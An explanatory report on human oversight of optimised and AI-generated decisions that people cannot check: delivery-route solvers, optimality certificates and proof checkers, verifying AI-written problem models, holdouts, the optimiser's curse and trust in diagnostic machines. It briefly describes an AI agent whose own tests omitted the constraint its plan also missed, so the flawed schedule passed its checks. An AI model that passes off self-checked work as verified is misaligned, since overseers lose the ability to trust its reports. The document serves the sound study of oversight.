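# Human oversight of AI-optimised decisions that people cannot independently check

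## What does it mean that people cannot check an optimised decision?

Optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics concerned with finding the best decision among many options. Organisations use it to run cooling plants, plan delivery routes, set prices, schedule school buses and match donated organs to patients. An optimisation system is software that searches for the decision that scores best on a stated objective while meeting stated constraints. Some of these systems are classical solvers, which follow fixed mathematical procedures. Others use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, or AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps.

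Someone is usually accountable for what such a system recommends, and laws and company policies often call for people to oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when needed, to reduce its risks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

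*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Companies install automatic control because the computer does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the computer does it well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in cases where the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

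### A delivery round with 20 stops

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits 19 addresses and returns, making 20 stops including the depot. The decision is the order of the stops. The objective is the quantity the system must maximise or minimise, in this case total driving time. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable decision must meet. Here, the van must visit every address and perhaps reach the pharmacy before noon. The software works only on a problem model, a simplified description of the world made up of the objective, the constraints and the data, which for a delivery round is mostly a table of driving times between stops.

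There are 19 choices for the first address, 18 for the next, and so on, which gives 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, written 19!. If every street takes equally long in both directions, a trip and its reverse have the same length, so there are 19!/2 different round trips. That is 60,822,550,204,416,000, or about 6 × 10^16 (Ruskeepää, 2011, *Solving Hard Traveling Salesman Problems*). A person who looked at one trip every second would need nearly two billion years to see them all.

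A computer can shorten the search by storing the quickest way to visit each group of addresses. It stores a separate answer for each address in the group that could come last, and works out the answers for larger groups from those for smaller ones. For 20 stops, there are about 5 million stored values, which Ruskeepää's desktop computer calculated in roughly nine minutes.

When the dispatcher gets the printout, she can check in a minute that it includes all 20 stops, but she cannot tell from the page whether a shorter trip exists. The mathematics package that Ruskeepää used also has a much faster default routine for the same problem. With about 19 stops, that routine found the shortest trip in only about 80 per cent of random cases. Its wrong answers are also valid round trips, often only slightly too long, so they would easily pass her check.

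### Feasible, optimal and right

The dispatcher can ask whether the plan is feasible (it meets all the constraints), whether it is optimal (no other feasible plan does better on the objective), and whether the problem model is right.

In 2021 Amazon released records of its drivers' routes for a research competition. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, describe 9,184 of these routes, with an average of 148 stops in the training set. William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, who won the competition, analyse one route with 127 customer stops in the University of Waterloo's *Amazon Zone Sticker*. According to Amazon's table of travel times, the driver's order took 12,431 seconds and the shortest possible order took 11,788, almost eleven minutes less. It is hard to tell from a map which of the two is shorter, but the team's solver produces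 a proof that its route is the shortest possible.

Finding the best plan and proving that it is the best can be separate tasks. Cook and Helsgaun worked with Daniel Espinoza and Marcos Goycoolea to find the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, Helsgaun had the winning tour the day after he received the data, but the group needed about two more months to prove that no shorter one exists. Some programs also produce a certificate, extra output that lets an outsider use a simple, separate program to confirm that a result is correct for the problem model without repeating the search.

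A proof of optimality applies only to the problem model. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* claims optimality only "when measured with the OSRM times", which are walking times estimated by routing software. If those estimates are wrong, the tour may not be the shortest on foot, even though the proof is still valid.

In the Amazon case, the model left out how parcels are packed inside the van. Amazon sorts parcels into zones, and each zone seems to correspond to one large bag. Drivers tend to finish one zone before starting the next so they can empty a bag, fold it and move it out of the way. The shortest-time model does not include the bags, so its best route jumps back and forth between zones whenever that saves a few seconds.

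Much of the apparent time saving comes from this omission. Over 1,107 high-quality routes, the drivers averaged 12,250 seconds and the shortest routes 10,853, a gap of 23 minutes. The best achievable average rose to 11,235 seconds when the University of Waterloo team required the stops of each zone to follow one another. It rose to 11,725 when the team also kept the zones in the driver's order, which removed more than 60 per cent of the saving. This does not prove that the drivers' order is right, because some of the pattern probably comes from Amazon's software. The University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through* explains that drivers start from routes the software computes and adjust them on the way. But their adjustments also reflect things that the models leave out, such as where a van can park and which roads are hard to navigate.

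So a person who is hopeless at judging whether a route is the shortest may be quite good at noticing what the model lacks.

### Five ways for a check to fail

An independent check tests a decision without trusting the system that produced it. Several things can prevent a person from making such a check, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

- There may be too many decisions for the time available. One example in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, is social media moderation. After an automated filter flags a post, a moderator has to judge it within seconds. More moderators, or fewer posts for each, would help.
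- There may be too many alternatives to a single decision. The dispatcher could spend her whole career on one 20-stop trip and not get through the other possibilities. Extra staff would make no practical difference.
- The reasons may not be legible. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who disagrees with a control computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement starts, unless the computer works by methods and at a speed that a person can follow. Those may be less efficient methods.
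- Nobody sees the outcome of the option not taken. Amazon's driver drove one route that day. The 11,788 seconds for the other is a sum of table entries, which are averages of past trips, and no van tested it in that day's traffic. A firm can get some evidence of this kind with a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases that it leaves to the old method so that it can compare the new one.
- The system may be more capable than its reviewer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98 per cent right. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some leading models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, even in specialised topics.

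The most natural way to review a decision is for an expert to work out the answer and compare. The physics case undermines this method because, when the two answers differ, people can no longer tell from the difference alone which is wrong.

When an AI and an expert disagree, the expert can be the one who is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics tests for AI, sorts each apparent mistake by a model into one of three groups: the model was wrong, the grader misread a correct answer, or the problem or its reference solution was defective. Physics problems have definite answers that people can eventually agree on, but there may be no such answer for a price list or a bus timetable. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI, usually with help from other AI, on tasks that the supervisor could not do or judge unaided.

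### Degrees of delegation

How much this matters depends on how much of its decision-making an organisation automates. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 framework for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Four degrees of automation cover most arrangements for planning decisions.

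| Degree | What the system does | What the person does | On the delivery round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Proposes plans | Makes the decision, with or without them | The dispatcher looks at a suggested route and draws up her own |
| Approval of each decision | Prepares a plan that has no effect yet | Accepts or rejects it | No van leaves until the dispatcher signs off its route |
| Supervision with power to stop | Puts plans into effect | Watches, and steps in when needed | Vans leave on computed routes, and the dispatcher can call one back |
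| Full automation | Puts plans into effect | Reviews no single plan | Routes go straight to the drivers, and a manager sees monthly totals |

A human "in the loop" usually means a person who approves each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this role from a human "on the loop", who monitors and handles exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person overrides the system by replacing its decision with another. Organisations can also combine these levels of oversight by setting operating limits within which the system may act without approval. For example, a firm might release every route under eight hours automatically and hold longer ones for the dispatcher's approval.

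*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. This slows the agent down, and users with many actions to approve tend to start approving them without proper review.

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers very different human contributions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car route planner. If the planner shows one route, the driver can take it or ignore it. If it shows the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable route, the driver's preference determines the result. If it prompts the driver for the purpose and time of the trip, it may end up recommending the train. The paper's test is whether different human answers could lead to different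 outputs, and merely being able to stop the system does not pass it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can turn advice into automation in all but name.

Organisations can produce the same result even when reviewers are unbiased. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads and limited training hindered overrides, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade them.

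### Value, dependence and oversight

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that nobody expects an accountant to verify a pocket calculator by hand, and predicts that company directors will have less need to oversee a task as machines come to do it better than people. The comparison works for arithmetic, where everyone agrees on what a correct answer is and anyone can rework a sample. It works less well for the delivery round, because a solver can add up the table of travel times perfectly and still produce a route that drivers have good reason to change.

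Keeping a person involved just for appearance is no better. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, firms have an incentive to claim that a human does and to leave the role vague.

Delegating decisions creates value when they turn out better, or cost less to make, than they would have otherwise. A firm that actually saves even a few minutes on each of thousands of daily routes benefits, whether or not anyone can follow how the solver chose them. An organisation is dependent on a system when it can no longer stop using it or correct it at acceptable cost. The same firm would be dependent if, some years later, no one left there could plan a route or notice that the travel times were wrong. When does handing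 over decisions that people cannot check create value, when does it create dependence, and what oversight is possible in each case?

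## What can be proved about a plan without working it out again?

The dispatcher with the 20-stop round cannot tell by looking whether a shorter route exists. For some problems, a solver can supply a short argument that settles the question. She then only has to follow the argument, without needing to trust the solver or know how it found the route.

### A proof by adding up constraints

Suppose a workshop makes two products. It earns 3 for each unit of the first and 2 for each unit of the second, and it wants to choose the quantities x and y that earn the most. Its labour, materials and machinery impose three limits:

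- maximise 3x + 2y
- subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6 and x ≤ 3, with x and y not negative.

A solver returns the plan x = 3, y = 1. Substituting these numbers shows that the plan is feasible: 3 + 1 is 4, 3 + 3 is 6, and x is exactly 3. It earns 9 + 2 = 11. Adding twice the first constraint to the third shows that no plan earns more.

| Constraint | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 4 | 2 | 2x + 2y ≤ 8 |
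| x + 3y ≤ 6 | 0 | (not used) |
| x ≤ 3 | 1 | x ≤ 3 |
| Sum | | 3x + 2y ≤ 11 |

Every feasible plan meets the constraints, so it also meets their sum and therefore cannot earn more than 11. The proposed plan earns exactly 11, so the reader can confirm that it is optimal without looking at any alternatives.

This is an example of linear programming duality. A linear programme is a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of quantities that can take fractional values. If a linear programme has an optimal plan, some set of weights proves that the plan is optimal. Those weights (here 2, 0 and 1) are the certificate. Finding them is itself an optimisation problem, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the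 problem's data. Weights can also prove that no feasible plan exists, by combining the constraints into something impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1.

Badly chosen weights cannot make a poor plan look optimal. Multiplying the first constraint by three gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and because y is not negative, 3x + 2y ≤ 12. This limit is true but weaker, and it proves only that the plan worth 11 is within 1 of the best possible. The difference between the best plan found and the best proven limit is called the optimality gap. A small gap is often all a firm needs, because further searching may not be worthwhile once a plan is provably within 1 per cent of the best possible.

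### Whole numbers

Some quantities, such as vans or operations, must be whole numbers, unlike litres of paint. Suppose the workshop's products come only in whole units and its first limit falls from 4 to 3.5. The best plan is now x = 3, y = 0, which earns 9. The old weights prove only that 3x + 2y ≤ 10, and no other weights give a tighter bound, because the fractional plan x = 3, y = 0.5 would earn 10. Duality alone therefore leaves a gap of 1 between the best plan's earnings and the bound.

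Rounding can close this gap. If x and y are whole numbers, so is x + y, and x + y ≤ 3.5 can be tightened to x + y ≤ 3. The old weights then give 3x + 2y ≤ 9.

Splitting the problem into cases also works. If y is 0, the plan earns at most 3 × 3 = 9. If y is at least 1, x is at most 2.5 and therefore at most 2. The plan then earns 3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x, which is at most 7 + 2 = 9.

Branch and bound does this splitting systematically. On the delivery round, a solver might separate the routes that go straight from the bakery to the school from those that do not. It uses duality to calculate a limit for each case, and drops a case if the limit shows that no plan in it can beat the best one found so far. It keeps splitting the remaining cases, and when none are left, the best plan found is optimal. If the user stops the solver early, the limits on the remaining cases still give a proven gap.

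### Why some proofs are very long

In 1954, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson published the shortest tour of 49 cities in the United States, with a duality proof short enough to check by hand. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, could not give a proof that short for their much larger problem, which had taken more than 136 CPU-years to solve (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year).

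The certificate consists of the tour, a tree of cases and a set of duality weights for each final case. Before the problem is split into cases, the weights prove that no tour is shorter than 142,381,678.2 units. The tour found is 142,382,641 units long, less than a thousandth of one per cent above that limit, and the cases close the remaining gap. The checking program has 6,646 lines of code and does not use a linear programming solver. It ran for about 569 hours, roughly 1/2,000 of the time needed to solve the problem. It spent nearly all of that time confirming 826 unusual constraints that the solver had added, and only 70 seconds checking the limits for the final cases.

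A person could read the 6,646 lines, but nobody could do the 569 hours of arithmetic by hand. An earlier tour of Sweden took 84.8 CPU-years to prove optimal, and the University of Waterloo says it seems unlikely that there will ever be a proof of this that people could check without a computer.

The claim "there is a route shorter than 12,000 seconds" has a short proof, which is the route itself. The claim "no shorter route exists" is generally hard to prove because it covers every possible route, and nobody knows a form of proof for such claims that is always short. Whether one exists is the open question that computer scientists call NP versus co-NP. Some individual problems do have short proofs, as the workshop and the 49 cities show, but a user cannot count on getting one.

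The size of a certificate can therefore limit what can be checked in practice. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) describes a computer proof of one case of Chvátal's conjecture, a mathematical claim about families of sets. An earlier team had solved this case in a single run without producing a certificate, and noted that one would have exceeded a terabyte, too much for the checker. The 2026 proof split the problem into 38 parts, whose certificates totalled 14 gigabytes and took 1,970 seconds of processor time to check.

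A checker may also be able to avoid reading the whole proof. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), the checker tests a claim that a logical formula has no solution by sending randomly chosen queries to several proving programs. On formulas with up to 250 variables, this was several orders of magnitude faster than reading a full proof. The method shifts work from the checker to the proving programs, which did about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver.

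### What the solver records and what the checker does

A certifying algorithm outputs an answer together with a certificate that the answer is correct. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, gives an example that amounts to dividing people into two groups so that no two who clash are together. The certificate is the division itself if one exists, and otherwise a ring of clashes with an odd number of people. If Ann clashes with Ben, Ben with Carla and Carla with Ann, two of the three must share a group, and anyone can see this without knowing how the program found the ring.

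For large search problems, the solver records each step of its reasoning, a practice called proof logging. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step in the log follows from earlier ones. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* that the checker can be much simpler than the solver because it needs no search strategy. The annual competition for programs that solve logical formulas has required such logs for years.

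Version 10 of SCIP, an open-source solver for whole-number problems, added an option to write certificates for exact solutions. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), the certificate file begins with the problem in exact arithmetic, the best plan and the claimed limit. It then lists derived constraints, each of which the solver may justify only by a weighted sum of earlier constraints, by rounding or by splitting into cases. The same three steps settled the workshop problem.

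The method also works for plans made up of successive actions, such as a robot's movements. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, use two separate checkers. One runs through the plan, confirms that it reaches the goal and adds up its cost. The other checks a certificate that no cheaper plan exists. The certificate describes a set of situations, each paired with the cost of reaching it, and proves three facts about the set:

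- It includes the starting situation at zero cost.
- No action can lead out of it.
- It contains no situation in which the goal has been reached for less than the plan's cost.

Together, these facts rule out every cheaper plan, however long, without listing any of them.

### Wrong claims by leading solvers

Most commercial solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. This is fast, but small errors can build up until the solver discards the case that contains the best plan, and the output then looks the same as a correct one.

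Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, used proof logging to find such errors. They tested 1,786 benchmark problems from dozens of fields, all made up of yes-or-no decisions. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly claimed optimality nine times on four of the problems. One problem can produce several false claims because the method calls the solver repeatedly as it adds constraints. A version of SCIP that uses exact arithmetic gave four wrong results. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors, so programming errors may be the cause.

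Four problems out of 1,786 is a low rate, and a delivery firm could probably accept it. The same rate matters more when a mistake could kill someone. Van Caudenberg and colleagues note that hospitals use solvers of this general kind to match kidney donors with recipients.

Recording the proofs added 10.7 per cent to the median running time, but it at least doubled the running time for a tenth of the problems. The median proof took almost six times as long to check as the problem had taken to solve. The checker finished checking 712 of 741 proofs within the limit of ten hours each. So a check that is simpler than solving can still take longer. Ihalainen and colleagues expect improved checkers to reduce checking times considerably.

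Certification also limited which problems the method could solve. The method solved 951 problems within an hour each when it used Gurobi as its optimiser and produced no proofs, while the best version that produced proofs solved 741.

SCIP 10 has a similar trade-off. Hojny and colleagues report that its exact mode takes roughly seven to eleven times as long as its default mode. Of the 350 test runs that at least one version could finish within two hours, the default mode finished 342 and the exact mode 161. Writing and checking the certificate together take no longer than the solving itself.

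The SCIP certificate also doesn't cover the simplification that the solver performs before the main search, such as removing redundant constraints. The certificate's proof of optimality applies to the simplified problem. SCIP separately checks that the final plan is feasible for the original problem, but if the simplification wrongly removed a better plan, this certificate would not reveal it. For problems with only yes-or-no decisions and whole-number data, a separate method can certify the simplification too.

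### Who checks the checker?

A checker is also a program and can have bugs. One safeguard is to keep it short enough for people to inspect. A stronger one is formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that the checker accepts only valid certificates. SCIP's certificates have both an ordinary checker and a formally verified one.

*PBLean* (2026) compares two tools of the stronger kind on the same problem, which involves a network of 101 points. CakePB, a verified program that runs on its own, checked the certificate in under a second. PBLean took about 200 seconds because it turns the result into a theorem inside Lean, a general-purpose system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Mathematicians can then use the theorem as a step in a longer proof. A firm that only wants to know whether its plan is optimal has little reason to use the slower tool.

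The strongest example of people trusting a result without working it out again comes from mathematics, where AI systems now write proofs of research-level theorems and Lean checks every step.

### When an AI agent writes the problem model

So far, people have written the problem model. AI agents now draft these models from plain-language descriptions and rewrite existing ones so that solvers run faster. Rewriting can cut solving time by orders of magnitude, but a model that loses a constraint in rewriting may also be easy to solve, and its answer will be wrong.

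Developers usually test a rewrite by solving both versions on sample data and comparing the results. Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) show in *FLARE* how this can fail. For a routing problem, an earlier AI system had proposed an extra constraint that ruled out any loop of three stops including the first. This is harmless with four or more stops, because such a loop would leave some out, but with exactly three stops the constraint forbids the only possible route.

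FLARE has an AI agent write a proof that two versions of a model are equivalent for all possible data, and Lean checks the proof. When applied to earlier AI-generated work, FLARE found five invalid constraints and four rewritten models that were wrong or relied on unstated assumptions. But the agent also translates both models into Lean's language, so the proof applies to the original models only if that translation is correct.

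*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the translation by checking the two finished models directly, for one set of data at a time. In one example, goods must cross two links in a row, which cost 1 and 2 to open. An agent replaces these two decisions with a single decision to open both for 3. The new model cannot represent some of the old plans, such as opening only the second link and sending nothing, but those plans were wasteful. RPX therefore allows the models to have different plans, as long as there is a proof that any feasible plan in either model can be converted into a feasible plan in the other that costs no more. Such a proof guarantees that the best plans in the two models cost the same.

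RPX certified agent-written versions of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, some with more than a million variables. The median check took 0.312 seconds, and none took longer than a minute. In a separate test, it rejected all 12,544 deliberately invalid certificates. Nobody has formally verified the checker, which has 3,893 lines of code. The 240 certificates already existed, so these figures don't include the work of producing them.

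Neither tool can show whether the first model was right. In an example from *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to schedule 36 operations. The hospital had one robotic scope for all its operating rooms, so no two operations could use it at the same time. The agent left this constraint out of both its program and the tests it wrote for that program. The schedule passed those tests but failed an outside evaluation.

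Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error. The agent misread the task once, and the mistake carried over into both the plan and the check. Repeating the same tests would not have helped. VERAS compares each finished plan with constraints reconstructed from the task description. Using GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, VERAS passed 46 of 107 planning tasks, compared with 38 for the same model in OpenAI's standard coding tool. The team had used results on these tasks while developing the system, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. A clean result covers only the constraints someone thought to include in the checks.

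### Confining a rule that nobody has verified

An organisation can sometimes get a guarantee without a certificate for each plan by limiting what the unverified part of a system can do. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) applies this idea to data networks, where many customers compete for limited capacity. An automatically generated rule decides which requests to serve first and which routes to prefer, but it cannot assign capacity. A conventional program, the trusted allocator, lists the possible routes, removes any that are too slow, and assigns one only if every link on it has enough spare capacity.

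The proof is short. The network starts within capacity, and the allocator accepts a request only if the network will still be within capacity afterwards. So the network stays within capacity after any number of requests, however the rule ranks them, even at random.

It could still make poor use of the network, because the guarantee covers feasibility, not optimality. In 150 test cases, the generated rule achieved on average 95.8 per cent of the best possible value, measured by the priority of the requests served, compared with 94.0 per cent for a simple rule that serves the highest priorities first. The design allows a language model to write the rule, but the prototype used a numerical search over ten parameters. These results therefore do not show how well an AI-written rule would perform, though the feasibility proof would still apply to it. A company can apply the same principle by setting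 operating limits in its policy.

### What a certificate leaves out

Van Caudenberg and colleagues call the difference between what a user specified and what the solver received the "trust gap". People often write specifications in a readable formal language, which another program translates into the solver's format. If the translation contains an error, even a valid proof from the solver is about the wrong problem. The researchers' prototype logs every step of the translation so that a separate checker can confirm it.

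This verifies only the steps that follow the formal specification, so the specification itself can still be wrong. In one of their own examples, two pigeons each need a hole, no two may share, and there is only one hole, so the task is impossible. If the data also list one of the pigeons as a hole, the task becomes possible, because no rule prevents a pigeon from being a hole. The translation and the solution could both have valid certificates despite this error.

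A certificate holds only for the problem model, as with the walking tour of South Korean bars. If the machine behind the limit x ≤ 3 could really make only 2 units, the workshop would have a certified plan that it could not carry out. A plan that meets every constraint may also work badly for the people it affects, as happened with some school timetables. To find such errors, an organisation needs people who know the work, or results from plans it has used.

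## Can measured results replace a check of the reasoning?

An organisation that cannot follow a system's reasoning can still measure the results of using the system. These results can expose errors that no certificate covers. For example, the driving times of delivery vans can show that the system's table of travel times is wrong.

Breast cancer screening is a good example. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the second group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

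Researchers evaluated AI-supported breast cancer screening without having to reconstruct how the software reached a score. They counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

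The trial was very large, had a randomly chosen comparison group, and included follow-up of women whom screening had cleared. Few organisations that adopt an optimisation system have evidence like this.

### Running the old method alongside the new one

Suppose a delivery firm's routes take 400 minutes on average in February. The firm installs new routing software on 1 March, and the March average is 380 minutes. In a before-and-after comparison, the software appears to have saved 20 minutes, but the drop may be due to melting snow or fewer orders.

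The firm could separate these effects with a holdout, by planning a randomly chosen tenth of its March routes with the old method. If those routes average 385 minutes, the software saves about 5 minutes per route, and the other 15 minutes of the reduction came from something else.

The choice of which rounds use the new software must be random. If dispatchers keep the awkward rounds for the old method, the new software will look good because its rounds are easier. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to record.

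Before-and-after comparisons also tend to overstate the benefit of new systems. Firms are most likely to look for new software after a bad spell, and results often recover partly on their own.

If the new method is better, every route in the holdout takes longer than it needs to. The two groups can also interfere with each other, for example if vans on the new routes occupy loading bays that the other vans need. The firm can then randomise whole depots or whole days, as engineers can in live trials of cooling control, but this gives it fewer independent comparisons. A permanent holdout also supplies data that the new system's own actions have not distorted.

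### The optimiser's curse

A firm often has to use estimates to choose between options it can't yet try. The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

A firm might compare 100 delivery plans that would all save the same amount of time. Its estimate for each plan contains a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of an error) of one minute. Because the plans are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error in its favour. If the firm picks that plan, it will overestimate the time saved by about 2.5 minutes on average.

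The overestimate grows with the number of options, assuming that they are equally good and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve:

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, give figures for three options. The average overestimate is 0.85 if their true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. At one standard deviation, the firm picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

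The estimated times for the possible orders of a 20-stop delivery round are all sums of the same few hundred travel times in a table, so the orders are not independent options. But a solver that minimises the total will still tend to pick links whose listed times are too low. The Amazon route that looked almost eleven minutes shorter than the driver's would therefore probably have saved less than that on the road, even without the problem of the parcel bags.

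One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of all the options. If the true values vary around an average m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the adjusted version of an estimate x is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the average plan saves 2 minutes, the best estimate is 10 minutes, and the two variances are equal. The adjusted estimate is then 6 minutes. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the adjustment lowers the saving the firm should expect from the top plan but doesn't change which plan comes first. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both used this general approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

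The adjustment depends on knowing how much the options really differ. Testing the winning plan against a holdout avoids this problem, because the errors in the new measurement are independent of the errors that made the plan win.

### A reported gain of 60 per cent where there was none

Researchers often estimate the benefit of a decision rule without such a test. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers published in the leading journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. Each paper used data to build a better decision rule and reported how much it would improve results. All but two relied on a statistical model to predict what would have happened under the new rule, and 35 of them used the same model that had produced the rule.

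Bastani and colleagues simulated placing refugees in cities to get as many as possible into work. They built the data so that no placement rule could do better than chance, yet a standard evaluation method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent. Earlier studies had used such methods to estimate gains of 22 to 75 per cent from real data. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates of this size when the true gain is zero, but it doesn't show that the earlier estimates are false.

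A model that accurately predicted past outcomes can still make large errors when used to evaluate a new rule, because the rule leads to different choices from those in the past data. Many of the papers nonetheless used this accuracy to defend their estimates. Some researchers split the data, using one half to choose the rule and the other to evaluate it. This doesn't solve the problem if the models built from the two halves share the same simplifications, because the second model then repeats the errors that made the rule look good in the first.

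If past placements were random, researchers can evaluate the new rule without a model of outcomes, by looking only at refugees who happened to go where the rule would have sent them and weighting those cases by how likely each placement was. About a tenth of the records would be usable with ten equally likely cities, but there may be almost none with thousands of possible decisions. Past data would hardly ever contain the exact order that a solver picks for a 20-stop round. Bastani and colleagues say that one of the teams behind the earlier refugee studies has begun making estimates without such a model, and that its preliminary results look promising.

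### When outcomes are visible only after action

A supervisor who tracks a machine's results can still reach the wrong conclusion if she sees only some of them. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem mathematically, using the example of a doctor who decides, with advice from a machine, whether to order a biopsy. Only the biopsy reveals whether the patient has the disease, so without one the doctor never finds out whether the machine was right.

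The same steps repeat for each patient:

1. The doctor forms her own opinion, and the machine gives its recommendation. She knows how accurate she is. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she has a belief about how likely each possibility is.
2. She combines the two opinions and orders a biopsy if the disease seems likely enough. If they disagree, she follows the machine when her trust in it is high and her own opinion when her trust is low.
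3. If she orders a biopsy, she compares the result with the machine's recommendation and updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. If she does not order one, her belief stays the same.

Suppose a better machine would flag 90 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones, while a worse machine would flag 60 per cent and 20 per cent. The doctor's accuracy is in between. When a biopsy confirms a flag, the odds that the machine is the better one rise by half, because 90 is one and a half times 60. When a flag turns out to be a false alarm, the odds halve, because 10 is half of 20.

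Suppose the machine is in fact better, the doctor trusts it, and 50 of her next 1,000 patients are sick. She sees 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so she trusts it less. The machine also correctly cleared 855 healthy patients, while a worse machine would have raised 190 false alarms. This is strong evidence for the machine, but she ignores it because no biopsy confirmed that the cleared patients were healthy.

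Eventually she trusts the machine so little that she follows her own judgement. She then orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine cleared, and learns that it was often right. Her trust recovers and she starts following the machine again, but the false alarms begin to reduce it once more, and in the model this cycle repeats indefinitely.

The danger of trusting a machine that is worse than the doctor's own judgement is greatest when many patients are sick. If half of 1,000 patients are sick and she follows the machine, she sees 300 correct flags and only 100 false alarms, so her trust grows. She never learns about the 200 sick patients the machine missed. If the early results had been bad by chance, she might have gone back to her own judgement and discovered that the machine was worse.

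| | Few cases need action | Many cases need action |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is better | Her trust rises and falls forever | She learns that it is better |
| The machine is worse | She learns that it is worse | She may learn the truth or become convinced that it is better |

The boundary between "few" and "many" depends on the machine's accuracy. With the numbers above, it is about 16 per cent of patients for the better machine and 36 per cent for the worse one.

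These results assume that the doctor learns whether a patient has the disease only when she orders a biopsy, and that she treats cases without a biopsy as no evidence. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that changing either assumption is enough for her to learn whether the machine is better. She could see every outcome, or she could also count the unverified cases by considering how likely each combination of her opinion and the machine's would be if the machine were better and if it were worse. The second method requires her to know how common the disease is and how often she is wrong.

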